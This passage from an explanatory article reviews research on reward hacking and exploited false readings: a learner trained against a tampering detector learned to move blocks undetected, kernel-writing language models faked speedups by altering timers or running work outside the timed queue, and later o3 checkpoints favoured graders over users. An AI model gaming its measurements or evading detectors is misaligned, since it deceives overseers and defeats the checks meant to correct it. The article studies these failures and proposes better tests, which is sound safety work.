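REALab covers only errors that arise between the software's calculation of the reward, which was always correct, and the learner. When a solar meter misreads its panels, the error comes before the reward is calculated, so nobody has the correct number to compare with the reward.

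### Asking about one action while taking another

The experiments tested decoupled approval, in which the learner asks a supervisor about one action while carrying out another. The method's guarantee assumes that, in any given state, the corruption adds the same amount to the supervisor's score whichever action the learner asks about.

Suppose the supervisor gives a score of 3 for picking up an apple and 0 for pushing a block, and that pushing a block adds 20 to whatever score arrives. An ordinary learner receives 3 when it picks up the apple and 20 when it pushes the block, so it learns to push. A decoupled learner pushes the block with some probability p, regardless of which action it is asking about. Its average scores are:

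apple: 3 + 20p

block: 0 + 20p

The apple stays ahead by 3, whatever the value of p.

The argument fails if the corruption favours particular answers. A learner might, for example, persuade its supervisor that pushing blocks is a good idea, which would raise the score for pushing more than the score for apples. The method also needs somebody who can judge actions the learner didn't take. A billing meter can't do this because it records only what happened.

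The table shows the results for the main learners. Those labelled "policy gradient" adjust the probabilities of actions directly, as A2C does.

| Learner | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, reward read from the blocks | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
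| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Standard, reward received directly | 6% | 14.8 |

The learner in the last row had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% presumably came from accidental collisions. Decoupled approval with policy gradient also fell to 6%.

Most of the improvement came from approval itself, though. Tampering fell from 78% to 26% or 18% before the researchers added any decoupling. An approval score already reflects an action's long-term consequences, so the learner has to consider only the next score and gains nothing by crossing the room to reach a block it could move later. The approval learners did tamper when a block lay in their way, and then went back to collecting apples.

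Making an agent look only one step ahead would do less to prevent tampering that takes a single step. For example, a plant controller that could change its meter's calibration with one command could profit from doing so without planning ahead. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* warns that the benefit of such short-sightedness probably depends on the task.

The supervisor in these experiments was also unusually good. Its scores came from a neural network that the researchers had already trained to do the task well, using the correct rewards. The results, which average two training runs per learner, show that decoupling can protect good advice from one kind of corruption, but not how to obtain good advice when the designer can't measure the true reward.

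### A detector that worked until a learner trained against it

The same researchers tried a more obvious remedy, which was to train a neural network to recognise tampering, using labelled examples from learners that tampered and learners that didn't. They subtracted a penalty from the reward in proportion to the network's estimated probability of tampering, and ended the episode if that estimate went above one half.

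The detector performed well at first, catching every episode that contained tampering by a standard learner that had not been used to train the detector. As a training signal for the learner that received its reward directly, it also reduced tampering from 6% to 2% and never cut an episode short.

When a learner read its reward from the blocks and trained with the detector, it took longer to discover tampering. It eventually found a way to move the blocks without being detected. It tampered in 84% of episodes, including 46% of all episodes in which it tampered without triggering the detector's cut-off. Its true return was 1.2, hardly better than with no detector.

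This result shows that accuracy figures for any check on readings can be misleading. The detector's perfect accuracy was measured on a learner that had never had a reason to avoid detection. Putting a penalty in the reward gives the learner that reason, and training then steers it toward cases where the detector is wrong.

### Larger learners and a badly chosen measure

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) examines how reward hacking changes as learners become more capable. In one of its simulations, the learner controls some of the cars where a slip road joins a motorway. The designers want short journeys but reward high average speed. Larger neural networks learned to hold up the cars on the slip road so that motorway traffic could keep moving quickly, which raised both the average speed and the average journey time.

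In some of these experiments, true reward held up as the learner became more capable, then dropped sharply when the learner switched to a different kind of behaviour. Tests on a small learner would therefore have given little warning about a larger one.

The speeds in the traffic simulation were correct, so the fault lay in the choice of measure, as it did in OpenAI's boat race. A learner might discover a false reading just as suddenly, since a small network could easily miss an opportunity that a larger one finds. The traffic result makes this plausible, but testing it would require an instrument that gives false readings.

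### A profitable error in the simulator

Learners often train in simulators because mistakes there do little harm. A simulator calculates its readings from equations, usually in small time steps, and the calculation can go wrong even when the equations are right.

Take a disturbance x that should die away at a rate proportional to its size. The simplest method, called explicit Euler integration, calculates each new value from the previous one:

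x(next) = (1 − a h) x(now)

Here a is the rate of decay and h is the length of the time step. If a is 10 per second and h is 0.01 seconds, the disturbance correctly shrinks by a tenth at every step. If h is 0.3 seconds, the bracket equals −2, so the disturbance changes sign and doubles in size at every step. This numerical instability makes the simulated system swing more and more wildly, while the real one would settle down.

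Researchers at the US National Renewable Energy Laboratory came across such a case while training learners in a simulated power grid, with a reward calculated from the grid's simulated frequency (Prasad, Hassanaly and colleagues, 2024, *Discovery of False Data Injection Schemes on Frequency Controllers with Reinforcement Learning*). The best of three training runs earned a reward of 1,085, compared with 584 and 590 for the other two. That run's frequency record contained sudden jumps, and the researchers concluded that the learner had exploited a numerical instability.

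They inferred this from the shape of the record and didn't work out how much of the reward came from the instability. Replaying the same actions with a shorter time step would be a good way to find out, because a spurious swing should shrink or disappear while a genuine one should remain. One run in three is also weak evidence of how common such cases are.

The reward that came from the instability would not exist on a real grid, so the learner would lose by relying on it. The danger comes earlier, in choosing among the trained policies, because a team that ranked these three by simulated reward would have picked the one that exploited the error.

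### Learners that change what a market measures

Xie, Mo and Sinopoli (2010), in *False Data Injection Attacks in Electricity Markets*, showed that someone who could falsify the measurements used to run a power grid could use them to profit from trading. Xie and colleagues (2011) then formalised the economic effects. In both papers, the researchers worked out the profitable strategy themselves. Later experiments tested whether a learner could discover a profitable weakness on its own.

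In a 2021 simulation, a learner controlled the electricity demand at nine points in a rural grid. Its reward was the income of nine generators in the same area, minus a penalty for impossible commands. The generators sold reactive power, which grid operators use to keep voltages within safe limits. The learner could not control the generators' offers, but it learned to vary demand in ways that made the grid need more reactive power from them.

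The researchers trained 15 such learners separately and tested them on 12 weeks of unseen data. All 15 earned more than they would have by following normal demand, by an average of 323%. Normal demand would have overloaded a line three times in those weeks. The learners averaged more than 2,200 overloads and more than 3,100 cases of low voltage.

Checking the meters in this market would have found no false readings, because the grid did need support and the generators did supply it. The market paid generators for solving a problem even if they had caused it. As in the traffic simulation, the observed reward rose while what the designers cared about, here the health of the grid, got worse.

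The researchers made the weakness easier to find. They tripled the demand throughout the grid so that the learner's share would be large enough to matter, and they gave the operator no remedy except buying more reactive power. They also tried a second learning algorithm, which found nothing of note in the same market. If a learner used to test a market before it opens finds no weakness, the market may be sound, or the learner may have been the wrong one for the job. Wolgast, Wenninghoff and colleagues, in *ANALYSE*, have since proposed a software suite for searching simulated energy systems for such weaknesses.

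Financial benchmarks are a closer parallel to a faulty meter. A benchmark is a published figure, often calculated from recent trades, meant to show what something is worth. Many contracts pay out according to a benchmark, so someone who holds them can influence the payout by trading in the underlying market.

Shearer and Rauterberg (2022), in *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, simulated a market with one trader in this position and many others who had no stake in the benchmark. The manipulating trader followed simple fixed rules in some experiments and learned its strategy by deep reinforcement learning in others. Manipulation made the trader do worse in the market but brought it much larger gains from its benchmark holdings. For example, if it lost $1,000 on its trades and gained $3,000 on its contracts, a supervisor who saw only the trades would think it was trading badly.

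The total gain of everyone trading in the simulated market, including the manipulator's gain from the benchmark, went up. But this total left out the people who held the other side of the benchmark contracts, and under natural assumptions, their losses paid for the increase.

The learner tampered with the benchmark, so it no longer reflected what the market would otherwise have shown. It was false only in that sense, since every trade behind it took place and the arithmetic was correct. No law of physics determines what the number should have been. The other traders followed simple rules and didn't learn, so the simulation can't show whether real traders would notice the manipulation and trade against it.

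### Finding an opportunity in noisy data

In the benchmark simulation, the researchers set out to study manipulation and gave their trader a reason to attempt it. *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) measured how hard it is to find a profitable manipulation. It simulated a market for a single asset in which each trade moves the price, partly temporarily and partly permanently. Tsaknaki, Macrì and Lillo first showed that manipulation could be profitable in this market and calculated the best strategy for a trader who knew exactly how the market worked.

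Then they gave two methods the same limited amount of data. One assumed the correct formula for how trades move prices and estimated the unknown numbers in it. The other was a reinforcement learner that had no formula and learned directly from its results.

The results depended on how much the price moved at random. With moderate random movement, the reinforcement learner discovered profitable manipulations. When prices were calm, the method with the formula did better. When prices were very erratic, neither method succeeded, because the random movements hid an opportunity that was still there.

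Noise is therefore one reason a trained learner can miss something that an optimal policy would use. A learner should easily notice a meter that reports 5 kilowatt-hours every midnight, because the signal is steady, but it might never distinguish an occasional, slightly high reading from ordinary variation. With a cleaner signal or more data, it could.

*Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* treats unintended manipulation as a form of badly specified reward and calls for both careful reward design and regulation.

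### Trading agents with corrupted data

In all the market simulations described so far, a learner's own actions produced its profit. Other researchers have corrupted a trader's data from outside. In *Gray-box Adversarial Attack of Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Trading Agents*, Ataiefard and Hemmati (2023) set an adversary against three automated traders in simulated markets, and the false impression of the market cost all three money. The adversary reduced a basic reinforcement learner's profits by 139%, turning them into a loss. It reduced the profits of a combination of several learners by 94% and those of a company's trading software by 86%.

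Many newer trading agents use a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text, to read market data and news and decide what to buy. In *TradeTrap*, Yan, Mei and colleagues (2025) tested two types. The adaptive agent chooses which tools and data to use, while the procedural agent follows a fixed series of stages. Each started with $5,000 and traded a technology-heavy set of about 100 large US stocks. The researchers replayed prices from one October and corrupted one input at a time.

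The table gives the total return over the month, without and then with the corruption.

| Corrupted input | Adaptive agent | Procedural agent |
|---|---|---|
| News | 11.59% → 5.26% | not reported → 5.83% |
| Record of past trades | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Current holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The adaptive agent made more money in one case, when it received false figures for its holdings. The figures showed that it didn't own a stock it had already bought, so it bought more. Prices happened to rise that month, and the larger holding gained value. The agent profited by luck, not because it had learned anything about the false figures. It also took more risk, and its risk-adjusted return fell slightly. In a falling market, the same mistake would probably have increased its losses.

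By contrast, false figures hurt the procedural agent. They showed that it still held a stock it had already sold, so it kept selling. The simulation allowed agents to sell shares they didn't own, which loses money when prices rise, and the agent lost most of its capital.

Meanwhile, the agent's reported cash balance rose because every sale brought in cash. Yan and colleagues saw the loss because they measured performance by the agent's real net worth. If a designer had trained an agent to increase its cash balance, the same false figures would have increased its reward, and training would have strengthened the behaviour that ruined it.

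In one test, an agent received false prices that showed Microsoft and Apple shares falling by about 60% and recovering the next day. It bought during the apparent crash and sold after the apparent recovery. An accounting system that used the false prices would have recorded an overnight gain of about $3,000 on the shares the agent bought, but they were never available at the low prices in the real market.

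The figures in *TradeTrap* come from one month of prices, with no trading fees, and some comparisons are unclear. Yan and colleagues describe the procedural agent's 5.83% return under false news as close to its normal performance, but its normal returns in the other tests were below 1%. The news test therefore can't show how, if at all, the false stories affected that agent's returns.

The agents also had no chance to learn from the corrupted data, because Yan and colleagues didn't train them during the test. The researchers calculated returns from the true record of trades, so a false reading could affect an agent's score only by changing what the agent did. An agent could therefore profit from a false reading only by luck.

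## A solar-energy market in which agents back generation that never happened

SolarChain-Eval, by Ou, Xu and Zhang, is the most direct published test of whether reinforcement learners will rely on physically impossible readings. Its agents run a simulated solar market in which some of the generation reports are forged, and their decisions determine how much of the forged energy reaches buyers. Unlike the agents in *TradeTrap*, they encountered the false data during training. Luyao Zhang's Duke University faculty page lists the study as a preprint of 9 July 2026.

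The agents can't forge a report or alter a meter. The false readings are in the data whatever the agents do, so an agent that profits from them is exploiting them rather than tampering with them.

### The forged reports

The market covers Beijing, Shanghai, Chengdu, Shenzhen and Hangzhou, with ten solar installations, or nodes, in each. The data contain one report per node per hour for 30 days from 1 April 2026, for a total of 36,000 reports over 720 hours.

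The only real data are the hourly temperature and sunlight for each city, which the researchers took from a public archive. They drew panel areas between 18 and 64 square metres and efficiencies between 17.6% and 22.6%, then calculated each node's generation and added noise. To calculate each node's physical bound, they used the same kind of panel formula as Ou and colleagues, but kept the temperature correction between 0.78 and 1.08 and capped sunlight at 1.08 times the clear-sky value.

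The researchers then forged 1,800 of the reports, or 5%, and marked each of them as rejected. The simulator counts a report as a violation if it exceeds the bound by more than a rounding error or if it carries the forgery label. It treats the whole of such a report as invalid. If a node with a bound of 5.6 kilowatts reported 8, all 8 would count, including whatever it had really produced. The invalid supply X in any hour is the total of these reports. (The published formula takes the largest of this total and two measures of the excess over the bound, but the excess can never be larger than the reports themselves.)

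In the companion system SolarChain, Ou and colleagues use the same 36,000 records but block rejected reports before they can add to supply. SolarChain-Eval instead lets the agent's settings bring rejected energy back into the market, and records how much comes back. Because the researchers built in this route from a forged report to a sale, the experiment can test whether agents use it but not whether they would have found one on their own.

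### Three settings an hour

The agent governs the market but does not trade. Each hour it chooses three numbers. The reward ratio α is the share of the energy's value that goes to the producers. The liquidity ratio ℓ is the share that goes into the pool that buyers draw from. The burn rate b is the rate at which the market destroys the digital tokens buyers pay with. In this simulator, a higher burn rate lowers demand.

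If α and ℓ add up to more than 0.98, the simulator scales both down. It also seems to keep α above about 0.05 and ℓ above about 0.20, since no learner's recorded actions went noticeably lower. If so, no agent could shut the market completely.

Ou, Xu and Zhang trained three kinds of learner:

- PPO, or proximal policy optimisation, adjusts the probabilities of actions directly, as A2C does, but limits how far any one update can move the policy.
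- SAC, or soft actor-critic, tries to earn a high reward while acting as randomly as it can, an approach that Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018), in *Soft Actor-Critic*, introduced to make training more stable.
- DQN, or deep Q-network, is Q-learning with a neural network. It needs a finite list of actions, so it picks from 125 combinations, five levels for each setting.

The researchers compared the learners with a static policy that never changed its settings, a random one that chose them by chance, and a myopic one that accounted only for the next hour. They trained each learner three times from different random starting points and evaluated every policy on 90 simulated days.

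### From a rejected report to a sale

The α and ℓ settings together decide how much of the invalid supply the market backs, meaning how much it treats as if it were real:

β = (α + ℓ) / 0.98

At the maximum of 0.98, β is 1 and the market backs all of it. The supply behind the market is then the verified generation G plus the backed part of the invalid supply:

G_backed = G + β X

A share ℓ of this joins whatever liquidity L is left from the previous hour, and buyers can take as much as they want until the pool runs out:

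L_available = L + ℓ G_backed

energy cleared = min(L_available, demand)

The part of the pool that comes from invalid reports, ℓ β X, is what the benchmark calls artificial liquidity.

In one example hour, the pool starts empty and buyers want 0.20 megawatt-hours (MWh). The panels have produced 0.10 MWh, and forged reports add another 0.05. The agent sets α to 0.18 and ℓ to 0.8, so the market backs all 0.15 MWh and 0.8 of that, or 0.12 MWh, reaches the pool. Buyers take all of it. Without the forged reports, the pool would have held 0.08 MWh, so a third of the energy sold in that hour was never generated.

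If demand had been only 0.05 MWh, the market would have cleared 0.05 MWh with or without the forgeries. But with them, the next hour would have started with 0.07 MWh in the pool instead of 0.03. An agent can therefore profit from artificial liquidity some hours after the report that created it.

The forged reports also make the market look deeper and cheaper to trade in by lowering slippage, the extra cost buyers face when a market is too thin for their orders. The simulator calculates slippage as demand divided by the sum of available liquidity and 0.05. In the worked hour it is 0.20/0.17, or 1.18, but with genuine energy alone it would be 0.20/0.13, or 1.54.

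### What the physics penalty subtracts

Each hour's reward is a market score minus a penalty for physical violations, and the day's reward is the sum over 24 hours. In the example hour, the market score includes everything the forged reports did for the market, and only the penalty depends on whether the reports were forged.

To illustrate the trade-off between the two terms, suppose the market score is one point per MWh cleared and the penalty is λ points per MWh of invalid supply backed. The generous settings above would score 0.12 − 0.05λ. The most cautious settings, with α at 0.05 and ℓ at 0.20, back about a quarter as much invalid supply but clear only 0.023 MWh, so they would score 0.023 − 0.013λ. The cautious settings score higher only if λ is above about 2.6.

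Lowering ℓ from 0.8 to 0.2 removes nearly all the artificial liquidity, but it also cuts the genuine energy offered to buyers from 0.08 MWh to 0.02 MWh. This loss is large because the agent has no way to refuse only the forged reports. If it could accept the verified reports and refuse the rest, it would clear 0.08 MWh without any penalty, and any λ above 0.8 would make refusing worthwhile.

The real penalty was large. Learners trained with it scored between −22 and −23 points a day, while learners trained without it scored about 0.3. The first group is unlikely to have earned much more than 0.3 from the market, so most of their score must have come from the penalty, which averaged a little under one point an hour.

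### Training with and without the penalty

To test the penalty's effect, Ou, Xu and Zhang retrained the learners without that term in the reward and recorded violations and artificial liquidity as before. In the table, each arrow points from the result with the penalty to the result without it. The liquidity figures are daily averages.

| Policy | Reward per day | Artificial liquidity (MWh) | Mean liquidity ratio |
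|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | −22.35 → 0.27 | 0.1453 → 0.2238 | 0.40 → 0.85 |
| SAC | −22.26 → 0.26 | 0.0686 → 0.1925 | 0.43 → 0.76 |
| DQN | −23.23 → 0.32 | 0.1298 → 0.1874 | 0.52 → 0.76 |
| Static | −23.38 | 0.1803 | |
| Random | −25.46 | 0.1137 | |
| Myopic | −23.08 | 0.1009 | |

Artificial liquidity rose by 0.0785 MWh a day for PPO, 0.1238 for SAC and 0.0576 for DQN. SAC's nearly tripled. All three learners raised it by putting a much larger share of supply into the pool. Slippage also fell for all three, as the formula predicts when the pool is fuller.

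The direction is the same in every case, but the size is uncertain. PPO's increase varied so much from one simulated day to another that its standard deviation, 0.0678, was nearly as large as the average. Each figure also comes from only three training runs, so the ninety test days are good evidence of how those three trained policies behave but much weaker evidence of how another would. The same caution applies to the paper's finding that the penalised learners as a group earned more than the three simple policies (p < 10^−28). DQN, however, did slightly worse than the myopic rule.

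Even with the penalty, the PPO and DQN learners produced more artificial liquidity than the random policy did.

### A language model as planner and auditor

The researchers also tested whether a supervisor, the language model ChatGPT 5.5 mini, could catch problems the reward had missed. At the start of each simulated day, it acted as planner, setting limits on the three settings and choosing the conditions that would call for a closer look. When those conditions arose, it acted as auditor, reviewing individual decisions and either approving them or replacing them with its own. It took no part in training, so the learners had no reason to adapt to it.

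With the physics penalty in place, the auditor reviewed 34% to 37% of the hourly decisions and changed about 96% of those. Without the penalty, it reviewed 27% to 30% and changed between 83% and 89% of those. The model always produced a valid plan.

One logged decision shows the auditor at its best. At hour 15 of a test day, a PPO agent trained without the penalty proposed a liquidity ratio of 0.931, with the burn rate at 0.2. Violations in the incoming reports were at 0.14, above the audit threshold. The auditor cut the liquidity ratio to 0.200 and the burn rate to zero, citing the need to limit exposure to unsafe supply. By the market formulas, this reduced the share of invalid supply reaching the pool from 93% to 5%.

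The averages are much less impressive. The next table gives artificial liquidity in MWh a day.

| Learner | Penalty | Penalty and language model | No penalty | No penalty, language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 0.1453 | 0.1379 | 0.2238 | 0.1977 |
| SAC | 0.0686 | 0.0759 | 0.1925 | 0.1908 |
| DQN | 0.1298 | 0.1406 | 0.1874 | 0.1820 |
| Mean | 0.1146 | 0.1181 | 0.2012 | 0.1901 |

Without the penalty, adding the language model lowered the mean about 6%, from 0.2012 to 0.1901, and nearly four-fifths of that drop came from PPO. Restoring the penalty without the language model lowered the mean to 0.1146. With the penalty in place, adding the model raised the mean slightly.

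Two patterns in the logs may explain why the supervisor achieved so little even though it rewrote almost everything it reviewed. The physics condition held in 11% or 12% of hours, while a condition for gaps in supply held in 44%, so many audits may have had nothing to do with forged reports. Most changes were also far smaller than the one at hour 15. For SAC without the penalty, the three settings together changed by an average of only 0.021 an hour.

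The planner's limits may even have backfired by making cautious agents less cautious. Under the penalty, each learner's lowest liquidity ratios were around 0.20 when it acted alone and around 0.25 with the language model. Average ratios also rose, from 0.40 to 0.48 for PPO. The planner seems to have set a minimum that kept these agents from lowering their ratios as far as they had learned to.

The auditor changes 96% of the actions it reviews, but that rate alone doesn't show good judgement, because it could be correcting real problems or just replacing safe actions with its own. Ou, Xu and Zhang plan to test this by giving it actions known to be safe and counting the false alarms.

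### How much of the reward came from forged energy

Removing the penalty raises reward by 22 to 24 points, which is the most striking result in the experiment but also the least informative. Most of the increase occurs because the researchers no longer subtract the penalty from the score, so a policy that never changed its behaviour would score higher too.

It is harder to tell how much of the jump reflects changed behaviour, but the benchmark's physics violation rate gives a hint. This rate, which depends partly on the agent's settings, averaged 0.456 for learners trained with the penalty and 0.486 for those trained without it, a difference of only about 6%. The worst policy, the static one, had a rate of 0.487. If the penalty rises roughly in proportion to this rate, about 94% of it applied regardless of what the learners did, and only a point or so of the 22-to-24-point jump came from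 acting differently.

The large increase in reward therefore does not measure the profit from exploiting forged reports. Measuring that profit would require scoring both groups of policies by the market score alone. On that score, the learners trained without the penalty earned about 0.3 points a day. If an agent that refused the forged energy would at least have broken even, the forged energy added at most about 0.3 points a day.

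### Whether the agents learned to seek it out

The static policy's results weaken the claim that reward-seeking agents *discovered* the invalid energy. The policy is a generous fixed rule that learns nothing, yet it backed nearly as much invalid energy as the agents did. It produced 0.1803 MWh of artificial liquidity a day, while the learners without the penalty produced between 0.1874 and 0.2238 MWh, or 4% to 24% more.

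The random policy is a fairer baseline, since a learner's first actions are close to random. The learners without the penalty let in 65% to 97% more forged energy than the random policy's 0.1137 MWh. Training did move them towards settings that let in more forged energy, and the reward did not counteract this.

But those settings also let in more genuine energy. The agents could not accept forged reports and refuse genuine energy within the same hour, or the reverse, so a learner that was only trying to deepen the pool would have chosen the same settings. The agents' behavior fits this simpler account. An agent targeting forged reports would have had to open the market when there were many and narrow it when there were few. Without the penalty, these agents mostly chose a high liquidity ratio and left it there, and the average change in their settings from one hour to the next fell from 0.105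 to 0.028.

A market that sells energy nobody generated has failed, whether its governor favored forged readings or merely treated them the same as real ones. The word "exploit" in the paper's abstract suggests that the governor favored them, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

### Incentive and information

Unlike the robot in the shower, these agents could detect false readings. Each hour they observed both the verified and the reported generation, so they could calculate from any gap between the two how much of the supply was suspect. Without the penalty, they had no incentive to use this information.

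A rough calculation from the published averages suggests that the agents made little use of the information once they had a reason to. Without the penalty, SAC and DQN backed almost all invalid supply and put about 76% of it, or about 0.19 MWh a day, into the pool. The total invalid supply must therefore have been about 0.25 MWh a day.

With the penalty, SAC let in 0.0686 MWh of this. Its average settings, applied equally to every hour, would have let in about 0.07 MWh, so its reduction is about what one would get by turning everything down.

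PPO did worse than that. Its artificial liquidity under the penalty works out at about 58% of the invalid supply, although its liquidity ratio averaged only 0.40. If the invalid supply had been spread evenly over the day, even the most uneven pattern of ratios with that average would have let in only about 29%. So PPO must have set its highest ratios in hours with a lot of invalid energy, probably because these were sunny hours with a lot of genuine energy too, and its single setting for both gave it no better option.

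### Hours of shortage

In the worked hour, buyers wanted more than the panels had produced, so every invalid kilowatt-hour led to a sale. Such hours seem to have been rare in the benchmark, though this is inferred from average slippage, which was between 0.012 and 0.018 for every policy. If buyers had wanted 0.02 MWh in some hour and the pool had held exactly that much, the formula would give 0.02/0.07, or 0.29, many times the average. So demand can only have exceeded the pool occasionally or by tiny amounts.

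Trading volumes also suggest that the size of the pool made little difference to how much people bought. Among the learners trained with the penalty, SAC traded the most, 0.521 MWh a day, and PPO the least, 0.470. SAC burned almost no tokens, while PPO's burn rate averaged 0.10. By the formula, that rate would reduce demand by about 8%, which accounts for most of the gap.

If this is right, most of the artificial energy in the experiment sat in the pool and made the market look deep, but it was seldom needed to complete a sale. In a real market, the harm would depend on whether anyone later tried to draw on that energy, which would happen much more often if supply were scarcer.

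### A penalty that knows the answer

The penalty worked as well as it did partly because it used labels showing which reports the researchers had forged, and no real market has such labels. A report counted as a violation if it broke the physical bound or was labeled as forged, so the penalty applied even to forgeries within the bound. The "verified generation" that the agents observed came from the same labels.

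A real operator would have to use a detector, which would miss some forgeries. On these same records, Ou and colleagues found that the physical bound alone missed 13.8% of the forged reports. A learner penalised by such a check might come to rely on forgeries that the check misses, much as the REALab learner found a way round its tampering detector. SolarChain-Eval can't show whether its agents would do this, because they never faced an imperfect check.

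A perfect penalty also failed to remove the problem. PPO still produced 0.1453 MWh of artificial liquidity a day even when every forgery was labelled. Keeping rejected reports out of the pool, as SolarChain does, would have reduced that to zero without any learning, because X would be zero. A penalty makes sense where an operator can't refuse the reading, such as when the check is too uncertain to justify withholding payment, but it is an odd choice in a market that has already rejected the report.

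### What a decisive experiment would measure

The simplest missing test is to train the same learners, without the penalty, on data that contain no forged reports. If the liquidity ratio still climbs to around 0.8, the learners in the original experiment preferred deep pools and used forged energy only incidentally. If the ratio stays lower, the forged energy was attracting them. Training with and without the penalty, on data with and without forged reports, would give four groups. Comparing their results on the same market score would show how much the agents that used forged energy gained from it.

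A second change would give the agent separate settings for verified and rejected supply. It could then back all the genuine energy and none of the rest, so a learner that still backed rejected reports would show a real preference for them. The experiment would record both the invalid energy backed and the genuine energy turned away, because artificial liquidity alone doesn't show whether an agent is screening its supply or barely opening the market.

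Some versions of the market should be short of energy, so that artificial liquidity leads to actual sales. In others, a detector with known gaps should replace the labels in both the penalty and the agent's observations, and the researchers should use the true labels only for scoring. Comparing how much undetected forged energy the agents back early and late in training would show whether they learn to find the gaps.

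All of this would need many more than three training runs per learner, and test days from a month the learners had not seen. Ou, Xu and Zhang propose to vary how often forgeries occur and how severe they are, to change the weights in the reward, and to compare their penalty with learning methods that treat safety as a limit. The last comparison matters because a large enough reward can always outweigh a penalty. In the example hour, an agent that valued a cleared MWh at three times the made-up price would have gone back to selling the forged energy at any λ below 7.8.

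## Code-writing agents that report speeds the hardware cannot reach

In the solar market, the researchers forged the readings and built in a way for agents to profit from them. Agents that write fast programs have found false readings without such help. Their reward depends on how long a program takes to run, so the sensor is a clock, and some of its readings are impossible because they imply speeds the processor cannot reach. These agents are large language models rather than small maze learners, and several research groups have counted how often they gain from a bad measurement.

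Most of the programs are kernels, short pieces of code that carry out one step of a larger calculation, usually on a graphics processor, or GPU. AI companies run the same kernels billions of times, so a faster one saves money. A researcher asks a language model to rewrite a kernel, checks that the new version gives the right answers, and times it. The usual measure of success is the speedup:

speedup = reference time / new time

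A kernel that takes 0.5 milliseconds when the reference takes 1.5 has a speedup of 3. Speedup is the reference time divided by the kernel's time, so it has no upper limit, and a clock reading close to zero produces a very large reward.

### The fastest time a processor allows

A processor can move only so many bytes per second between its memory and its arithmetic units, and it can perform only so many operations per second. Dividing the work by each rate gives two times. At best the processor moves data and calculates simultaneously, so the whole job takes at least as long as the slower of the two:

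minimum time = max(bytes moved / memory bandwidth, operations / arithmetic speed)

Engineers call this the roofline or "speed-of-light" bound, although light has nothing to do with it.

Nvidia's H100 GPU has a rated memory bandwidth of 3.35 terabytes per second, so a kernel that must move 1 gigabyte through memory needs at least 0.3 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.05 milliseconds would require 20 terabytes per second, six times what the memory can deliver. If the reference implementation takes 1.5 milliseconds, the false reading gives a speedup of 30, while the hardware allows at most about 5.

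The arithmetic limit matters for kernels that perform many operations on each byte. *SOL-ExecBench* (Lin, Modi and colleagues, 2026), an Nvidia benchmark of 235 kernel-writing problems, gives the example of a kernel that moves about 126 megabytes and performs 427 operations per byte. The benchmark's GPU has a bandwidth of 8 terabytes per second, so moving the data takes at least 0.016 milliseconds, but the arithmetic takes at least 0.06 milliseconds. A reported time of 0.03 milliseconds would therefore be impossible, even though the memory could move the data in that time.

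The tester has to enforce the conditions under which the bound holds. If data from the previous run is still in the processor's fast on-chip memory, the next run doesn't have to fetch it and can legitimately beat the memory limit. Lin and colleagues therefore overwrite that memory before every timed run. They also lock the processor's frequency, because a chip that runs faster than the tester assumed can do more arithmetic per second.

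Their benchmark replaces the speedup with a score tied to the limit:

score = 1 / (1 + (time − limit) / (baseline − limit))

With a baseline of 100 microseconds and a limit of 50, a kernel scores 0.5 for matching the baseline, 0.67 for taking 75 microseconds, and 1 for reaching the limit. The formula would give 10 for an impossible time of 5 microseconds, but the benchmark requires a review of both the kernel and the limit whenever a time is below the limit.

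### Training on an incomplete measurement

*CUDA-L1* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write kernels for KernelBench, a public set of 250 tasks. The reward was the speedup over each task's reference program.

A GPU can work through several queues of instructions at once, but KernelBench's timer covered only the main queue. The model learned to write kernels that put work on other queues, so the timer could stop before the work was finished. In an early version of the system, 82 of the 250 kernels exploited this gap, and the overall speedup appeared to be 18x although the calculations were no faster. After the researchers made the timer wait for every queue and closed other loopholes, the final system had an average speedup of 3.12x and a median of 1.42x. Because the two averages come from different versions of the system, their ratio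 doesn't measure how much of the original figure was false.

Li and colleagues also describe elaborate precautions against noisy timing. They ran each kernel and the reference in random order for 30 minutes on a dedicated GPU, which gave tens of thousands to a million rounds of measurement. They discarded results that varied too much between batches. If a speedup exceeded 3×, or was more than twice the previous best, a second GPU of the same type had to reproduce it to within 10%.

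These precautions guard against random error, but they don't reveal when a timer measures the wrong interval. A second GPU with the same timer would show the same false speedup.

The model also found other loopholes. Some kernels returned a placeholder, and the real calculation ran only when the correctness check read the result, after the timer had stopped. Users of the published code, not the researchers, noticed this loophole. Other kernels shrank the task or returned stored answers.

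To make training less vulnerable, Li and colleagues had a second model examine any kernel whose reward jumped, with the three most similar known exploits for comparison. They also measured each reward in standard deviations from the average and capped it at 1.5. If the average speedup is 1.2 and the standard deviation 0.4, a false speedup of 18 lies 42 standard deviations above the average. The cap keeps that one reading from dominating the training, but the false reading still earns as much reward as a very good genuine speedup of 1.8.

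Training may also affect how a model treats graders in general. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark and colleagues (2026) took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They taught each version that its grader wanted one thing and its users or developers wanted another. Later versions were more likely to do what the grader wanted.

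### False times and true times for the wrong work

The agents in SOL-ExecBench weren't trained further. Several agents worked on each problem separately, submitted kernels for timing, and in the next round could build on any solution that had passed. An exploit that passed could therefore spread to the other agents, much as training reinforces a rewarded action.

Lin and colleagues rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total. They say they caught these through automatic checks while the kernels ran and through code review by a language model.

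| Kind of exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions | Was the measured time right? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less precise arithmetic than the task required | 259 | 6.4% | Yes |
| Altered timing functions | 134 | 3.3% | No |
| Work on a queue the timer did not cover | 100 | 2.5% | No |
| Reuse of stored answers | 67 | 1.6% | Yes |
| Other kinds | 29 | 0.7% | Varies |

The last row is the total minus the other rows, assuming no submission counts twice. The table covers only what the checks caught, so the true number of exploits could be higher.

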